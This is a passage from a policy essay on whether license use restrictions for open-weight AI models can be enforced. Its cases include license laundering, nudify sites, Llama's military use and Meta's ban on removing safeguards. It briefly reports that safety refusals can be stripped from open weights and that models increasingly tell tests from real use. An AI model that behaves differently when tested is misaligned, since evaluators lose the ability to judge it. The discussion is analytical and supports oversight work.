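The figure of 35.5% depends heavily on the compatibility rules used. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's rules to the same stage, the conflict rate was 3.2%, and with the rules from an earlier study it was 1.1%. They reasonably attribute the gap to the older rules' lack of provisions for AI-specific licenses. But their own rules probably count too many conflicts. Those rules require every application to include the model's license terms, whatever license covers its own code. That makes sense if the application ships the weights.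 Many repositories, though, may contain only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, where the original license is still displayed. An MIT license on that code applies only to the code, and the BLOOM license exempts accompanying code from the use restrictions. Some of the conflicts are therefore probably not breaches, and the study doesn't show how many.

In the later study, *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 longer chains, from a dataset through a model to an application. They called the loss or replacement of license terms "license laundering". In 62.3% of the chains, at least one dataset, model or application had no declared license. Among the chains where every license was known, 37.5% lost at least one category of license along the way.

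The headline percentages are weak evidence about RAILs because most of what they count concerns the terms of datasets. One popular language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has an Apache 2.0 label, and 1,656 applications use it. Of the 21 datasets its developers declare, nine have no license and three require derivatives to stay under the same terms. The owners of those datasets may have a complaint, but nobody has removed a ban on harmful use. It is also unclear whether the complaint would succeed, because Henderson and Lemley think a model will rarely resemble a work in its training data closely enough to count as a derivative of it.

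The step from model to application is more relevant. Applications kept the model's AI-specific license in 4.2% of cases and had a permissive license instead in 77.9%. Of the 321 applications of StarCoder, BigCode's code-writing model, that had a known license, 314 dropped the AI-specific one. The 4.2% rate is ten times the 0.4% in the earlier study, but the samples differ because the later study includes only models whose developers declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Both studies are also limited because an application's license may cover only its own code.

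Copyleft has the same weakness, but 39.0% of copyleft licenses survived the same step. Jewitt and colleagues think this is because copyleft has decades of software tools to support it and RAILs have nothing similar. Some of the applications' developers may have chosen the GPL for their own reasons. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with Muñoz Ferrandis's hope that developers will learn to treat use restrictions as a custom. If they had, many more of them would at least mention the restrictions.

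Neither study measured what the student in the example did, which was to fine-tune a model and re-upload it under another license. This is the clearest kind of breach, because the new version contains the weights. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with altered or missing terms, but they give no count.

### Finding violations

For ordinary software, companies have programs that list every component of a product and warn when licenses conflict. These programs read the files where a project lists the packages it needs, but models usually aren't listed there. A model's name is somewhere in the code instead, and its training data is listed, if at all, in an optional tag on Hugging Face. Jewitt and colleagues know of no tool that tracks a license from Hugging Face to GitHub.

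Better tools could fix much of this. The 2025 study includes a prototype, LicenseRec, which looks for a license that satisfies all the terms an application has inherited. It found one for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, so most developers could fix the problem by changing the license label and adding the license text. Jewitt and colleagues want Hugging Face and GitHub to show the licenses of a project's components next to the project's own license and to warn of conflicts. They also recommend tools that generate a machine-readable list of the datasets and models inside a product. They advise owners who need compliance to add a contract or restrict access to the download, which would make the model less open.

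None of these tools would detect a forbidden use, and McDuff and colleagues want new tools that would. An application can include an exact copy of the license and still violate it by screening asylum seekers, and the model's developer has to wait for a journalist, a victim or an employee to report it.

BigScience reserved a right to restrict BLOOM remotely when someone violates the license, but it has no means of doing this to downloaded copies. It could block an offender from a service it controlled. A downloaded copy, however, is a file of numbers that works without contacting BigScience, even on a computer with no internet connection. If a developer built a remote switch into the software that came with a model, users could load the weights in a different program.

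### When a statute requires the terms

California has tried to back a license term with public law. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers of generative AI systems to place a hidden marker in the content their systems produce, so that others can identify and trace it. Under the 2024 text, as Henderson and Lemley quote it, a developer that licenses its system must require the licensee by contract to preserve the system's ability to add the marker. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

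Henderson and Lemley see very little incentive for anyone to comply with this if the weights are not under copyright, because the developer would be revoking a permission that the licensee may never have needed. Their doubts apply more to the contract term than to the duty to stop, which the act imposes directly on the licensee, whoever owns the weights. But a company that got the model from the student's MIT upload could argue that it was never the laboratory's licensee, and the 96 hours begin only when the developer finds out. The act also protects only one safeguard and does not require developers to ban harassment or medical use.

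Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures prohibit the harmful conduct itself. Such a ban applies to everyone, wherever they downloaded the model, and is written through a public process rather than by a company's legal department. Many of the uses that RAILs forbid, such as defamation, are already unlawful in many places. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge one advantage of private terms, which is that a developer may forbid some hate speech and disinformation that the First Amendment prevents American governments from banning.

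## What a license can do against deliberate misuse and stripped safeguards

Critics of RAILs argue that someone who is ready to break the law will also break a license, and that the developer can neither monitor a downloaded copy nor recall it. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded Llama model unless users publish them or send them to Meta. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 200 companies and organizations, opposes restrictions on open-weight models, but its signatories concede that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

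The lack of enforcement may help explain why some lists of forbidden uses are so long. Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compares 30 such policies. On average, developers of open-weight models forbid 24.5 categories of use, and developers of closed models forbid 20. Klyman suggests that developers may have less to lose by banning a use if they can't enforce the ban. But the gap is small compared with the variation within each group, and Klyman also offers another explanation, that open developers often use the standard RAIL list.

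### Fake nude images in San Francisco

"Nudify" websites let a user upload a photo of a clothed person and pay for a fake nude of that person. In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the owners of the 16 most-visited sites. The Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) reports that the sites had more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year.

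Chiu's office blames freely available open-source image models, which people adapted for this purpose. It does not name Stable Diffusion or any other model, so the case doesn't establish whose license the sites broke. If one of the sites ran on the original Stable Diffusion, the breach would be fairly clear. That model's license does not ban impersonation, but it does forbid unlawful uses, and the lawsuit alleges violations of state and federal laws against deepfake pornography and child pornography.

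No model developer had taken the sites to court. In *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026), Chiu called it surprising that nobody had gone after them. The first result came in May 2025, when a court approved a settlement with Briver LLC, the alleged operator of two sites. The company agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again, according to *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025). By February 2026, a second defendant had settled, the city expected default judgments against at least three more, and 11 sites had shut down, at least in California.

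A developer could not have achieved as much with a license. It would first have had to find out which model ran on a site's servers. If it then won, the court might have ordered the site to stop using that model, and the operator could have switched to another. The injunction against Briver applies whatever model the company uses. Some companies that register web addresses also helped the city take sites down, though they had no contract with any model developer. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the city sent the two companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in their stores. Federal law also reaches publishers, and TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) describes one such action.

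The lawsuit has not come close to ending the practice. Eighteen months after filing it, the city was still trying to serve papers on one defendant. Victims can rarely sue for themselves, because the images carry no mark identifying the site that made them. In a survey for UNICEF that Mantzarlis cites, 1.2 million children across 11 countries said they had been targeted with a fake nude.

### Llama and the Chinese military

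In the second case, the license names the forbidden use. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that six researchers from three Chinese institutions had adapted an early version of Llama into ChatBIT, which was meant to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

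Meta's terms prohibit military use, warfare and espionage. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Finding a breach is usually the hard part, but here the researchers had described their work in an academic paper. Even so, Pomfret and Pang note that Meta had limited ways of enforcing the policy. Under the later Llama 3.2 license, for instance, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. Any dispute goes to the courts of California, which a Chinese military institute has little reason to obey.

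*Beyond the Binary* cites the case as evidence that license terms are often hard to enforce, and concludes that access to the weights matters more than legal restrictions. RSIS (2025), a Singapore institute, also points to the difficulty of enforcement. The case supports that conclusion well, but it is much weaker evidence that releasing Llama made the PLA stronger. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. They had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president, called "a drop in the ocean", though Meta had an interest in playing the matter down.

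The same policy does affect people who mean no harm. Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electric company that is considering using Llama to manage the city of Burlington's grid. The policy forbids this because the grid is critical infrastructure. Meta invites researchers and government agencies to request permission for prohibited uses and decides case by case, and a utility with a legal department will probably ask first.

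### The ban on removing safeguards

Many developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people can remove such safeguards much more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed one.

Meta uses a contract term to prohibit users from stripping safeguards. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the download page for one of its smaller models, includes a policy that forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", to enable functions that Meta has disabled, or to help anyone else do these things. Meta repeated the clause for Llama 4.

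The clause makes removing the safeguards a breach, even if nobody puts the modified model to a harmful use. This gives Meta a reason to ask a hosting platform to take down a stripped version. According to Bengio and colleagues, such takedowns are a significant barrier for many casual misusers, though a motivated one can still find a copy elsewhere. The platforms don't need Meta's clause, because they can write the same rule into their own terms of service. But Klyman reports that Hugging Face and GitHub have struggled to enforce their policies across thousands of models.

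The word "intentionally" limits the clause to deliberate acts. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose. Such users have not broken the license, and standard tests may not reveal the change to them.

A more serious objection is that the clause may deter honest safety researchers more than misusers. Testing a safeguard requires attacking it, and the clause has no exception for research. Researchers also publish what they did under their own names, which reveals the breach to Meta, while someone who strips a model to commit fraud does not publish it.

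*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how usage terms discourage researchers from testing models for flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning. Some researchers feared lawsuits, and some delayed publishing their findings or shared them only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws.

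Their evidence applies only partly to Llama because it comes mainly from hosted services. Their account of the effects on research also rests on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Meta cannot suspend a downloaded copy, so a Llama researcher faces only a legal threat, which is weak if the terms are unenforceable. However, Klyman reports that some developers leave use restrictions out of research models because the restrictions could deter safety testing. Neither work includes a count of the studies that researchers abandoned.

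The objection is persuasive even without a count of the studies lost, because the clause does so little to stop determined misusers that losing even a few good studies would outweigh its benefit. The clause is also hard to reconcile with the open letter Meta signed, in which the signatories praise open weights for letting a broad community find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Meta could add an exception for good-faith research with almost no added risk, since the people who would abuse it already ignore the clause. Case-by-case permission is a poor substitute. Longpre and colleagues complain that similar access programs favor researchers with contacts at the company.

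### How much the worst users matter

The value of a license depends on who causes the harm. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | Number | Harm each (units) | Total harm | Share the license prevents | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 100 | 1 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Careless users | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Determined misusers | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 1,110 | | 1,200 | | 70 |

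The license removes 70 of 1,200 units of harm, or about 6%. If each determined misuser caused only 1 unit, perhaps because the model is too weak to help with anything worse, the total would fall to 210 units, and the license would remove a third of it.

If *h* is the harm that each determined misuser causes, the license removes 70 / (200 + 10*h*) of the total harm. This share shrinks as the worst misuse grows more harmful, and at *h* = 1,000 it is less than 1%. Better compliance would not change this much. With *h* at 100, the license would remove 200 of the 1,200 units of harm if every firm and every careless user obeyed it. Stopping just one of the ten determined misusers would remove 100 units, which is more than the 70 that the actual license removes.

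Nobody has measured the real percentages, and the example ignores any harm from discouraging research. It also treats the groups as fixed, although a careless user can become a determined one. Still, the example shows that preventing 70 units with a few pages of legal text may be well worth doing, whatever *h* is. Whether the license makes a model safe enough to release, however, depends almost entirely on *h*.

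### What other measures can reach

Defenders can accept all of this and reply that a license is one tool among several. Most users are not bad actors, as Klyman points out, and may follow a policy even when nobody enforces it. The license can guide these users while other measures deal with the rest. This reply is good only if the developer has those other measures in place and isn't relying on the license alone.

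Of these measures, only testing before release can keep a dangerous model out of everyone's hands, because the developer can still decide not to publish it. The tests have to allow for what misusers will do to the model afterwards. OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models and, according to Bengio and colleagues, reported that even versions modified for harmful purposes did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Such results are less certain than they look, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Testing also changes nothing if the developer skips it or ignores the results. *Beyond the Binary* criticizes Meta for releasing its most advanced models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

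Developers can also try to build safeguards into the weights, so that they remain in every copy, even one without the license text. The most promising approach is to keep harmful material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defenses added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. They add that bad actors have disabled safeguards and that developers can't yet reliably tell how robust a safeguard is.

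A developer that releases a model in stages gives it to progressively larger groups and can stop if something goes wrong. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a version of staged release in which each step toward openness requires evidence of safety. Contract terms are more useful in the early stages than after a public release, because the developer knows who has a copy and each recipient has signed an agreement.

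As Henderson and Lemley point out, a statute binds everyone, including the app stores and web registrars that misusers depend on. But it usually takes effect after the harm and is hard to enforce across borders, as the San Francisco case shows. A legislature could also settle who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm, which Bengio and colleagues find unclear.

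### The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that a senior White House official accused Moonshot of distillation, in this case training its own model on the output of an Anthropic model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers. A year earlier the Commerce Department had considered putting several of them on its Entity List, which would in effect have barred American companies from using their models without government permission. Another idea, mentioned in Lawfare, is to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

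The threat of restrictions prompted the open letter of 24 July. Its signatories argue that a ban would be the wrong response to the risks, because defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They also say closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined.

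Three days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever having advocated a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement for Anthropic, Amodei instead asks for tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He argues that a ban on use by American companies would do nothing about cyber or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The same reasoning applies to a license, which mostly influences legitimate businesses.

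Amodei and the signatories disagree about how bad the worst misuse could get (*h* in the example). The signatories expect wide access to strengthen defense. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He is most worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly while a defense would take years. He wants to settle the question by testing models before release.

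Export controls are also in dispute. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. He begins with two hosted models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a government license to give any foreign person access to them. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. No developer could do that with weights it had already published. Just Security warns that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that open models should still have to meet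 requirements to reduce risk.

Neither the letter nor Amodei's statement mentions use restrictions in model licenses. Meta signed the letter, though two years earlier it had cited its acceptable use policy to the American government as a safety measure. Hugging Face, where Muñoz Ferrandis made the case for RAILs, also signed. The closest the letter comes to a license term is its call, which Amodei endorses, for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. Such frameworks would protect developers from competitors, which fits Henderson and Lemley's expectation that companies will enforce bans on competition before bans on harm.

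The letter's silence on licenses is only modest evidence of what the companies think of them. A short letter against a ban need not list every safeguard, and much of the dispute concerns hostile governments and catastrophic attacks, against which a license is weakest. But the signatories did mention red teaming, evaluation and protections tied to demonstrated harms. They were trying to reassure Washington about open-weight models, and would have had good reason to mention license terms if they expected officials to find them reassuring.
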